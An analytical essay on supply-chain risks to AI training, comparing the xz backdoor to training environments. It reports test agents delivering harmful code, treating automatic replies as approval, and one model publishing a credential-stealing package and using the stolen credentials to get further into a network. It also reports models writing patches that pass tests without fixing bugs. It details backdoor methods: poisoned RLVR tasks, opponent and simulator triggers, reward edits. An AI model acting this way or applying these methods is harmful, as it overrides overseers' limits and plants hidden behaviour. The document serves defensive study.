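The word "completed" may overstate the result. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a final stage in which the simulated maintainer either accepted or blocked the harmful code, so the percentages seem to measure how often a model tried to deliver the code. They don't show how often a careful human would have accepted it.

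Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra sent harmless contributions before the harmful one and had other invented people praise them. Tan took a similar approach over a longer period. Astra's version worked on a simulated reviewer, who did not have years of experience with real contributors to compare it with.

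Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the test on eight models, using 100 invented scenarios and 200 to 500 runs per model. They also looked at the most common reason in the models' reasoning for stopping short of an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
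| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are slightly higher than in September, but the difference could easily be variation between runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same habits might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Anthropic models also recognized far more often that their conduct was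 being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that.

Astra's result has the opposite problem, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might behave differently if it believed the targets were real. That possibility offers little reassurance, since the agent in the July incident wrongly treated a real person as part of a simulation.

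### A package that nobody had to accept

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases from its own tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open, as Anthropic explained in a later assessment.

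In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install Python software. Within about an hour it had run on 15 real systems, according to the security company StepSecurity. One was a malware scanner at another security company. The package stole credentials from that company, and the model used them to get further into its network. Presumably the scanner ran the package to inspect it, so the check itself gave the model a way in.

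Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI, so no maintainer had to approve this one, and inventing a contributor would not have helped. A new package puts the attacker at a disadvantage because it starts without users, whereas liblzma was already on most Linux systems.

Such incidents were rare among Anthropic's tests. The company's first search covered 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the three incidents, according to the disclosure quoted in Willison (2026). That rate, about 1 in 23,500, isn't comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because AISI gave all its agents internet access and Anthropic meant to give its models none. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, turned up in August while the company was gathering material for an outside review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million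 transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

### What becomes cheaper for an attacker

A different AISI test gives a rough idea of what an agent's time costs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in a median of 15.4 hours for $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 42.6 hours for $429, or roughly $10 to $11 an hour. At that rate, the July agent's 34 hours would cost around $350. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the test involved no fake contributors and the price excludes the cost of setting up accounts.

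Automating the false identities alone would have saved little work in the xz case. Kumar's and Ens's known complaints come to about seven short emails in two months, which one person could write in an afternoon. Nearly all the labour went into Tan's real work on the project. Software can now do some of that work too. The July agent's bug fix worked, even though the agent's only goal in the project was to get its code accepted.

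The larger change is that one attacker can approach many more projects. A person would need a team to become a trusted volunteer in 50 projects, but an AI agent can write to all 50, follow each maintainer's habits, and reply immediately in the right tone. Maintainers gain no similar advantage, because somebody has to read every submission. The July agent submitted three versions of its harmful code in 34 hours, and each needed a careful reading.

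In the earlier invented example, 10 of 100,000 newcomers were patient attackers. If software let each attacker run ten identities, there would be 100 attacker identities, and the share of attackers among newcomers with a good two-year record would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. It would reach 1 in 100 if honest volunteers left far more often than attackers. Honest newcomers can use the same tools to write better patches and may stay longer as a result, which would lower the share. Nobody has measured either effect.

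Extra labour would hardly have shortened Tan's two-year wait to become a maintainer, because Collin first had to watch the project go through several releases with Tan's help. Collin also controlled access to releases. An agent can ask for that access more often and more politely than a person, but asking early raises suspicion, as it did for the people who wrote to OpenJS.

Running many identities also brings a risk that Tan didn't have. Identities that share a model and an operator tend to share phrases, habits and accounts, so a maintainer who exposes one may expose the rest. AISI's agents reused each other's accounts and left public notes about them. A careful operator would avoid this, but would have to supervise the agents more closely.

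The known incidents were too short to test whether an agent would pursue a slow campaign like the one against xz Utils. In Anthropic's, single agents worked for 10 to 34 hours, according to noze, and AISI's lasted four days in all. Only one maintainer is known to have faced sustained pressure to merge an agent's code, and a bystander warned that maintainer. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. This doesn't rule out a slow campaign, because if an agent sent only good patches for its first two years, neither maintainers nor monitors would have a reason to object.

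## Backdoors trained into models while the verifier stays honest

The July agent's harmful code was in a pull request, so a bystander could read it and raise the alarm. But a model that learns by trial and reward can pick up a harmful habit that exists only in its weights, where nobody can read it. Two experiments presented at conferences in 2026 created such habits without interfering with the scoring. One added tasks to a language model's training set, and the other supplied an opponent for a game-playing program to practise against.

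### Poisoned tasks with correct answers

Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can add tasks to the training set but can't change the verifier, the training program or the model. The attacker might publish a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to download it. Earlier attacks on language models poisoned the example answers that a model learns to copy, or the human ratings used to train a second model to score answers. RLVR uses neither, so the attacker can poison only the problems and their stored solutions.

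Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. The trigger is a long block of instructions around them, which leads a model to stop before solving the problem if it refuses the request. The verifier checks only the final answer, against a correct stored solution. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a response that solves the problem and meets the harmful request scores 1.

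The verifier has no rule against refusing. The penalty comes from the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works like the simple update rule in the first section, but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the multiplier for each answer is

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a poisoned task, refusing in six and complying in two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each harmful answer and −0.58 for each refusal. The update makes the harmful answers more likely, so the next eight attempts will probably include more of them.

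The attack works because safety training rarely removes harmful answers altogether. Guo and colleagues found that a model that nearly always refuses will still occasionally comply if asked often enough. But if all eight attempts at a task are refusals, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. The researchers therefore tried candidate tasks on other freely available models and kept 200 that gave mixed results. Without the check that a candidate could draw an answer both harmful and correct, the backdoor's success rate on three collections of harmful requests fell from 59–72 percent to 9–33 percent.

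A response that declined the harmful request and still solved the problem would also score 1, so harm itself doesn't raise the score. The attack depends on the trigger making such responses rare. Test suites for code have a similar gap, as the version-number task in the first section shows.

### How well the backdoor worked

The researchers used three training sets, with about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks, and added 200 poisoned tasks to each. The poisoned share ranged from 1.5 percent to 2.4 percent. The highest figure, for maths, is slightly above the "less than 2%" in the abstract. Training went through each set five times with eight attempts per task, so the poisoned tasks produced 8,000 scored attempts per set.

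The table shows the maths results for five freely available models with 3 to 14 billion weights. An attack counts as successful if at least one of eight answers to a harmful request is harmful.

| Model | Success, original model | Success after clean training | Success after poisoned training | Maths score after clean training | Maths score after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
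| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Science and programming gave similar results. Across all three subjects, the poisoned models' task scores were at most 0.4 points below those of the cleanly trained ones. Their safety scores on ordinary prompts fell slightly, but most of that drop also occurred with clean training. Someone comparing the two versions on standard tests would therefore have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

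A sixth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out long chains of reasoning, was even more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 84.2 percent after maths training. The researchers had wondered whether longer reasoning would help a model disregard the trigger. The attack succeeded 83 percent of the time with the shortest chains and 87 percent with the longest, and they took this to mean that reasoning strengthened the attack. A four-point difference is thin evidence for that, but it does show that longer reasoning didn't help the model resist.

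The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the training set. The backdoor worked about as well when the researchers mixed the same number into training sets of different sizes, so a trainer can't count on a large dataset to weaken it.

Some of the headline figures are less reliable. According to the abstract, the trigger reduces safety performance by an average of 73 percent. In the full results, the average attack success rate rises from about 14 to 69 percent, or 55 percentage points, and it is unclear where the 73 comes from. The starting figures also seem to come from requests without the trigger. Putting the trigger in front of requests to the original Qwen2.5-7B raised the average over the three collections from 14 to about 23 percent. The trigger is therefore a weak jailbreak even for an unpoisoned model, and training accounts for somewhat less of the rise than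 the table suggests.

Counting the best of eight tries is reasonable because a real attacker can ask again, but it is a poor measure of how often a single request succeeds. The success rate also depends on which program judges the answers. On one collection, the success rate of attacks on the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B was 72 percent with one judge and 49 percent with another.

These models were also easy to manipulate without a backdoor. A published method that rewrites each request using human persuasion techniques succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 62 to 84 percent of the time, and beat the backdoor on two of the three collections. The backdoor saves the attacker the rewriting, because the same trigger works with any request. A backdoor would matter more in a model that resisted the published methods, but the researchers didn't test one.

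### Defences against the poisoned tasks

Guo and colleagues tested four defences on a poisoned Qwen2.5-3B. Two add text to the prompt, either a plain reminder to refuse harmful requests or a short, automatically optimised suffix with the same purpose. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that are very unlikely under the second model. CROW briefly retrains the model on 100 clean examples to make its internal layers more consistent with one another. The defences lowered the attack's success rate from 68.9 percent to between 56.5 and 61.5 percent, a drop of about 10 points on average.

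CleanGen and CROW worked much better against a backdoor that the researchers planted by training the same model to copy 200 harmful answers, cutting its success rate from 78.8 percent to 28.5 and 23.5 percent respectively. Copying also damaged the model's ordinary safety and task scores more than RLVR did, and the backdoor spread less to other kinds of harm. It succeeded in 38.9 percent of tests on harmful agent tasks and malicious code, compared with 81.9 percent for the RLVR backdoor. The researchers think copying teaches a model particular pairs of prompts and answers, while RLVR changes how it decides whether to comply. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

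All four defences act on the finished model, and none examines the training set. Screening the training tasks would be the obvious precaution, since a harmful request stands out among maths problems. Guo and colleagues concede that their long trigger is easier to detect than the short trigger words used in other attacks, even when its wording is disguised. They also say the method currently works only for general jailbreak backdoors. They haven't shown that it could teach a model something subtler, such as a preference for one company's products.

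### An opponent that loses on purpose

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train agents (programs that learn to choose actions) to play games and control machines. To speed up training, developers often download a ready-made agent for their own to practise with. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack. In this attack, the supplied agent can see the game and make legal moves like any other player, but it can't read or change the learning agent's observations, rewards or weights.

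The supplied agent normally plays to win. Occasionally it stands still for four moves as a trigger, then watches the learner's next four. A small detector identifies those moves from changes on the screen with over 99.5 percent accuracy. If the learner also stands still, the supplied agent loses on purpose until the learner has gained a set amount of reward. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. If the learner does anything else, the supplied agent resumes normal play.

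The game's scoring is correct throughout, and the learner really does win those points. It learns the habit because reinforcement learning values an action by the rewards that follow it:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. The factor γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the learner regularly gets easy points by pausing after its opponent pauses, it learns to give pausing a high value in that situation. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can stand still, wait for the learner to freeze, and then play to win.

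The experiments tested two learning methods on three Atari games. The learner was either a network with a memory of earlier play or one that received only the last ten frames. The table shows the results for PPO, one of the two methods, when the supplied agent started a trigger with 3 percent probability. The return is the learner's total reward per game.

| Game | Learner has memory | Trigger worked | Return without trigger | Return when the opponent used the trigger in 30% of steps | Fall |
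|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Yes | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 | 84% |
| Surround | Yes | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 | 92% |
| Pong | Yes | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 | 74% |
| Surround | No | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Boxing | No | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 | 35% |
| Pong | No | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 | 39% |

The abstract reports peak values: a success rate above 90 percent and an 80 percent fall in returns. Across all 12 combinations of game, network and learning method, the trigger worked between 31 and 91 percent of the time, exceeding 90 percent in only one. Returns fell by more than 80 percent in three combinations, and only when the opponent used 30 percent of its steps for the trigger. When it used 10 percent, returns in the Boxing example with memory fell by 18 percent.

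The abstract describes the 3 percent as corrupted data, but it is the chance of starting a trigger during normal play. It doesn't appear to count the steps in which the supplied agent loses on purpose, so the attack may have altered more than 3 percent of the learner's experience.

Liu and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the usual training statistics look normal. However, their comparison across the three games used a trigger probability of 1 percent, while the main results used 3 percent. At 3 percent, one Pong player's ordinary return dropped from 18.9 to 15.3. A developer would notice this drop only by training a second player without the supplied agent, which the download was supposed to make unnecessary.

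Further training against normal opponents removed little of the backdoor. After 128,000 more steps, the trigger's success in one Surround test fell only from 83.2 to 69.5 percent. Training against a variety of opponents from the start didn't prevent the attack either. But the supplied agent needs extra code to keep track of its score and switch between winning and losing, and a developer who loaded only the network's weights into another program would not run that code. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation.

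All these experiments concern games and simple simulated control tasks, where an opponent's behaviour directly determines the reward. None involves a language model.

### A simulator that takes away control

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by supplying the simulator used in training. Robot developers usually train robots in a simulator, which receives an action and returns the next state of the simulated world. The developer's own program then calculates the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who writes the simulator but can neither see nor change the reward.

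The Daze attack sometimes adds a trigger to the state that the agent receives. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulator restores the normal state and training continues. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions. Random actions nearly always earn less than chosen ones, so the reward falls even though it is calculated honestly. The agent learns that obeying the trigger is the best policy, and its behaviour without the trigger needn't change.

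In three simulated robot tasks with the trigger in 1 percent of training steps, the trigger worked on the trained agents 92 to 99 percent of the time. In four Atari games, putting it in 0.3 percent of steps was enough for it to work at least 97 percent of the time. Without the trigger, the agents' returns were mostly close to those of clean agents. The researchers then moved two poisoned agents onto real robots. One drove into another robot at an intersection when it saw the trigger, and the other turned sharply while carrying a ball and dropped it. These runs show that the backdoor can survive the move to real hardware, but they are demonstrations without a measured success rate.

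Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to be difficult to detect, because developers deliberately add random disturbances to simulators to make robots more robust. Existing defences need clean training data for comparison, which a poisoned simulator doesn't provide. For now, they recommend using open-source or in-house simulators and inspecting the code, though they warn that inspection can miss things. In the simulated robot tasks, they marked the trigger with an artificial extra input, which a developer would probably notice. The tests on real robots and Atari games used more realistic triggers, placed in the images.

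### Rewards within the natural range

Some attacks do alter rewards, but they used to need implausibly large ones. In the Atari game Q\*bert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but two earlier attacks produced values from −5 to +6. A simple range check catches these, and many training programs limit rewards to a fixed range anyway.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024; published at ICML 2025) describes a way around the limit. The attacker waits until the agent has finished an episode, then edits the stored record, adding the trigger to moments when the agent did well and replacing the action it took with the one the attacker wants. The agent then learns from an altered record in which the attacker's action led to a good result. The attacker also changes the rewards, but keeps them within the normal range.

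This worked every time in five of the seven test environments, 93 percent of the time in a network-defence exercise, and 62 percent of the time in a simplified driving task with a tenth of the data poisoned. Under the same limit, the two earlier attacks mostly failed, with success rates of 0 and 4 percent in the game Frogger, although they still worked almost perfectly in Breakout. The verifier could stay honest here, but the training data would no longer match its scores. Comparing the stored records with a separate log would expose this attack, whereas the other three attacks leave no such mismatch.

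### Who is in a position to do this

The four attacks need different kinds of access, some of which a company that supplies training environments would normally have.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Would a supplier of environments control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | About 200 prompts in the training set | Yes, if it writes or collects the tasks |
| Losing opponent | A ready-trained agent, with the code around it | Only if the environment includes other agents |
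| Treacherous simulator | The code that turns each action into the next state | Yes |
| Edited memory | Stored training records, after scoring | Normally not, because the trainer keeps them |

The poisoned-task attack most closely matches how companies train language models, and it needs the least access. A task supplier often writes the verifier too and could corrupt it, but a buyer who tested the scoring might find out. If the supplier poisoned only the tasks and kept the verifier and stored answers correct, the same tests would find nothing wrong.

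An honest supplier can pass on poisoned material that it collected from someone else. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes how developers of AI agents get recordings of agents at work from outside vendors and public repositories, or collect them in an environment, and treats each source as a separate point of attack. Guo and colleagues took their science questions from a dataset that its makers had refined from web pages.

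*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning" because GRPO with a rule-based reward uses no outside ratings that an attacker could corrupt. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out Guo and colleagues' attack on RLVR, which comes in through the prompts. The 2026 paper also mentions an exception, in which untrusted computers, such as volunteers', generate the model's answers during training. The attacker then needs to control some of those computers, which a supplier of environments normally wouldn't.

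No one seems to have independently replicated the RLVR experiment yet, although Guo and colleagues have published their code. A useful replication would test larger models with stronger safety training, and would first run the poisoned tasks through the kind of content filter a careful company might apply to its training data.

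## What carries over from xz to training environments

A company that trains a model on other people's tasks relies on its staff to decide which environments to admit before training, and on a verifier to score each answer during training. A malicious environment can pass the admission checks, as the backdoored xz release passed the checks of the distributions that packaged it. A harmful behaviour can also pass the verifier if the verifier doesn't score it, even in an environment from an honest supplier.

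### Passing admission and passing the verifier

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Above all, the interviewees wanted a high reward to mean that the model had really solved the task. They also wanted moderately difficult tasks, and several asked for a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

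The poisoned tasks of Guo and colleagues would have met both requirements. Their stored answers were correct, and the selection that made the tasks effective as poison would also have made them seem well calibrated when a buyer examined them.

Gaps in verifiers are easier to measure. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, each with tests and the developers' fix. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the developers' fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs.

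With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix were accepted in 22.4 percent of the tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. One patch checked which functions were running and behaved differently when it found two of the project's tests among them. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so the rates may differ in others.

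Rajan also examined recordings of agents that researchers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The researchers had kept each recording because the agent's patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches worded differently from the correct fix, 169 gave a different result from it on a case that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of these, or 6.9 percent of the 873, to be wrong fixes. A second model agreed on 56 and marked 32 more, but no person labelled any of them. One wrong fix, which nobody had planted, removed two security checks from the part of a program that issues access tokens and still passed the tests.

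Some verifiers are much harder to fool. Rajan also ran an AI agent against 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, and it passed none of them by cheating.

A perfect verifier would not have stopped the poisoned tasks, and careful vetting of suppliers would not have removed the wrong fixes, because the test writers had made honest omissions. A malicious supplier can also exploit such omissions by designing tasks in which the rewarded answer tends to come with a harmful habit that the tests don't check for.

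### How the parts correspond

Most of the parts that Tan used have a counterpart in a training environment.

| In the xz attack | In a training environment | What an attacker could put there |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | Task data and fixtures, the prepared documents, databases and web pages that a task uses | A trigger, or hidden instructions to the model |
| Build scripts | Commands that set up the container | Changes to the grader or to network access |
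| Release tarball | The packaged image | Files that are missing from the source |
| Maintainer | The environment's supplier | An update that nobody else has read |

Task data can be as hard to review as xz's test files. Barber and Denain describe environments that imitate a holiday-rental site or a spreadsheet program, and a single one might support hundreds of tasks. Such an environment needs a lot of realistic content, and few buyers will read all of it.

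*Malice in Agentland* tested an attack through this kind of content. A teacher agent, whose recorded work other models learn to copy, encounters a trigger in a web page or a tool's output and then produces poisoned recordings. This affected 200 of 4,000 recordings in one test and 1,242 of 54,000 in a larger one. Barber and Denain say that some buyers of commercial environments also use them to generate recordings, so those buyers could face the same problem.

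The closest match to the release tarball is the wheel, a built Python package. The Environments Hub, a public exchange run by Prime Intellect, distributes environments as wheels. Like a tarball, a wheel can contain files that are in no public repository.

A malicious environment could also attack the buyer directly. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* explains how an environment can require secret keys, for example to pay for a model that grades answers. A malicious package could steal those keys. Running the package on an isolated machine with a limited key would reduce that risk, but would not affect what the model being trained learns.

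### Where the comparison breaks down

Every copy of liblzma built under the right conditions contained the payload, but a trained model might show a harmful habit in only 1 answer in 500. A tester who sends 500 prompts then has about a 37 percent chance, (1 − 1/500)^500, of seeing nothing wrong. If the habit needs a trigger that the tester doesn't know, the chance is close to 100 percent. Comparing two independent builds exposed the xz payload, but it doesn't work for models, because another training run with the same tasks and different random choices would produce different weights.

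A build script takes effect in one run, but training repeats a small signal many times. Suppose each update raises the odds of a habit by 1 percent. After 700 updates, the odds would have grown by a factor of 1.01^700, or about 1,060. A habit that started in 1 answer in 1,000 would then appear in about half of them, though no single update would have looked unusual. Real training is less regular, but repetition helps explain how 200 poisoned tasks were enough for Guo and colleagues.

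Attacking a training environment is also harder because it takes repetition. Tan needed to alter only one build file, but a single poisoned task would probably teach a model very little, so the attacker has to plant many of them, and each leaves evidence in the training set.

A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no readable source to compare them against. Distributions removed the xz payload by going back to an older version. A company that finds a poisoned environment can likewise go back to a copy of the model saved before that training, but must then repeat all the later training. Brief retraining on clean examples did little against the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted.

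A company can keep readable transcripts of everything the model did during training. Anthropic's search after its July incidents shows that searching past records on a large scale is possible. An investigator who suspected one supplier could start with the transcripts from that supplier's tasks.

### Why adding checks stops helping

Suppose that each check catches 90 percent of the faults in what it inspects, and that the checks fail independently of one another. Suppose also that 5 percent of faults lie where no check looks. With m checks, the share of faults that get through is

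0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^m

The table compares this with a company whose checks leave only 1 percent of faults uninspected.

| Number of checks | Missed when 5% lie outside all checks | Missed when 1% lie outside all checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

After the third check, nearly all the missed faults are in the uninspected part. A company with three checks would therefore gain far more by inspecting some of that part than by adding ten more checks of the same material.

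Assuming that the checks are independent is also optimistic. If all five always miss the same faults, they catch no more than one check would, and the rate stays at 14.5 percent. Companies that use language models to review the work of similar models may be close to this. Rajan lists as a limitation that one family of models wrote all the test inputs and did all the reviews.

The formula applies to faults that occur at random. An attacker who knows what the checks inspect will put the fault somewhere else, as Tan did with the altered build file, and the miss rate then nears 100 percent, no matter how many checks there are. If the checks missed faults independently, an attacker would get past five of them only once in 100,000 attempts.

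The measured size of the uninspected part also depends on which model is looking for it. Rajan's two attackers faced the same tests, but the newer model found a gap in more than twice as many tasks. A company that measures its verifiers with an old model will probably overestimate them.

### Who supplies environments

Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were building their own environments, but that the scale of the work had also created a market for outside suppliers. One was Mechanize, a startup that reportedly worked with Anthropic. Barber and Denain later found that established data companies, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, were selling environments too. Some software companies seemed to be helping AI developers build environments around the software companies' products. One founder noticed that developers were doing more of the work in-house, which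 saves money and keeps their training priorities secret.

*Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists two venture capital firms and insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the backers of one supplier of training environments.

According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A supplier could therefore earn $40,000 to $400,000 for 200 poisoned tasks, or less if they were simple maths problems, whereas the xz project never paid Tan.

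A supplier can also sell the same environment to several developers, and exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much. One tampered environment could therefore affect several companies' models, much as liblzma reached several distributions. The supplier might not need to know what each buyer was training. Rathbun and colleagues designed their attack for a general-purpose simulator, and to prove that it works, they assume little more than that acting at random is never the best policy.

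Smaller developers can get environments from open hubs. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises more than 2,500 community environments. The company has offered bounties to outside contributors, and it has used community environments in training and evaluating its own model, INTELLECT-3. A stranger's environment can therefore influence a model that many other people use.

### What screening they publish

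The Environments Hub automatically checks each upload's code style, whether the environment loads, and whether a small evaluation finishes. In the example settings, that evaluation uses five tasks with two attempts each. These checks can show that an environment works, but a poisoned one would pass them.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes more thorough screening by the developer of a language model. Before training, the developer prepares the environments so that solutions don't leak and isolates each task from the others' files. While the model works, the system restricts network access or blocks certain commands, using rules based on earlier cheating. Afterwards, the developer checks the transcripts with fixed rules and language models, and excludes confirmed cheating from the training data.

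These defenses are aimed at a model that cheats, not at a dishonest supplier. The network limits would still stop an environment from sending data out. The transcript review could also find poisoned tasks if the reviewing models looked for harmful answers as well as cheating.

Commercial suppliers publish much less, and Barber and Denain describe the market as largely "behind closed doors". Nobody they quote raises the possibility that a supplier might plant something malicious. Their interviewees worry instead that it is hard to tell whether a contractor wrote a task or left it to a language model. A developer therefore knows almost nothing about some of the people who write the tasks it trains on, even when the supplier is a well-known company.

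Large developers have recently become more cautious about some of their training environments. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both named these environments as one source of their models' misbehaviour, since a model can learn to cheat or cause harm for a reward. Neither company blamed a malicious supplier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring tools.

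### Whether anyone has poisoned one

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public record of a deliberately poisoned training environment. The nearest case is a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) notes that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach.

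These accounts describe stolen data, and none reports that anyone altered a training task. The breach still shows that an attacker can reach an honest supplier through ordinary software. Someone who can copy a supplier's tasks may also be able to change them, depending on which systems they entered.

A supplied environment can also fail without any attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the faulty setup behind its three July incidents was in a third party's evaluation environment. A similar mistake could get into a training environment.

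The lack of known cases in training environments is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Developers rarely publish what they train on, and a successful backdoor wouldn't lower a model's ordinary scores. The xz payload went unnoticed for five weeks even though anyone could examine the files.

### Admitting environments more carefully

The coverage arithmetic is a reason to combine checks that inspect different things. For an environment, these might include reading the tasks, recording which files and network addresses the container uses, and reviewing the model's transcripts. Rajan's results suggest that a program should settle any question it can by running code. In one experiment, 61.9 percent of the extra tests that a language model wrote to close gaps failed on the correct fix. Another model judged whether the new tests blocked the wrong patches, and it was wrong in 30 of the 61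 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the tests.

The comparisons were cheap to run. The inputs for the 873 patches cost $45.88 in model fees, about 5 cents each, whereas Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task. But the method needs a correct reference solution, which a malicious supplier can provide as easily as an honest one, so it would not detect a poisoned maths task. To catch one, people or language models would have to read the tasks, which takes more time and judgement.

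A buyer can also keep some checks secret, whereas xz's tests were public. Secrecy gives limited protection against a cheating model. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0. Blocking one way of cheating often left others open.

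Secrecy works better when the buyer inspects a random sample, because the supplier can't know which tasks to keep clean. If 200 of 8,200 tasks are poisoned, as in the maths experiment by Guo and colleagues, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned task. They must also recognise it, which would be harder with a subtler attack. Suppliers learn from every rejection, and honest ones need to know the reason so they can repair the task. If the secret tests affect the reward, the model can learn to satisfy them too, so a developer should keep some tests only for audits.

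Buyers could ask for the source of each environment and build the image themselves. One participant in the meeting of US agencies that Hamer and colleagues summarise already requests uncompiled code from suppliers and tests it. Comparing the rebuilt image with the supplier's would reveal files that exist only in the package, as Malka's comparison did for xz.

Comparing a rebuilt copy with the supplier's is difficult because honest copies often differ too. Set-up commands usually download other packages, which change over time. Recording the exact version of each package would make the copies more alike. It would also keep out a poisoned new release like the one that led to the Mercor breach, if the recorded version was clean. Suppliers may refuse to hand over their source code because it is most of what they sell. Rebuilding also can't expose a poisoned task, because the task's text would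 be in both copies.

Some fixtures have no readable source. Hamer and colleagues report that one participant observed that people can often tell when code has been disguised, even if they can't work out what it does. A buyer could therefore refuse any unreadable file that came without the program that generated it, much as Lins and colleagues proposed for test files.

Even a supplier with a long good record should not be able to change everything alone, since such a record does little to rule out a patient attacker. A buyer could have different people write the tasks and the grader, and review every update as if it were a new environment. The Environments Hub already lets users install a specific version instead of the latest one. But one founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". A full review of each one would be slow, and reviewers might start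 approving small updates without reading them.

Guo and colleagues found that the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the training set, so limiting each supplier's share would help less than it seems to.

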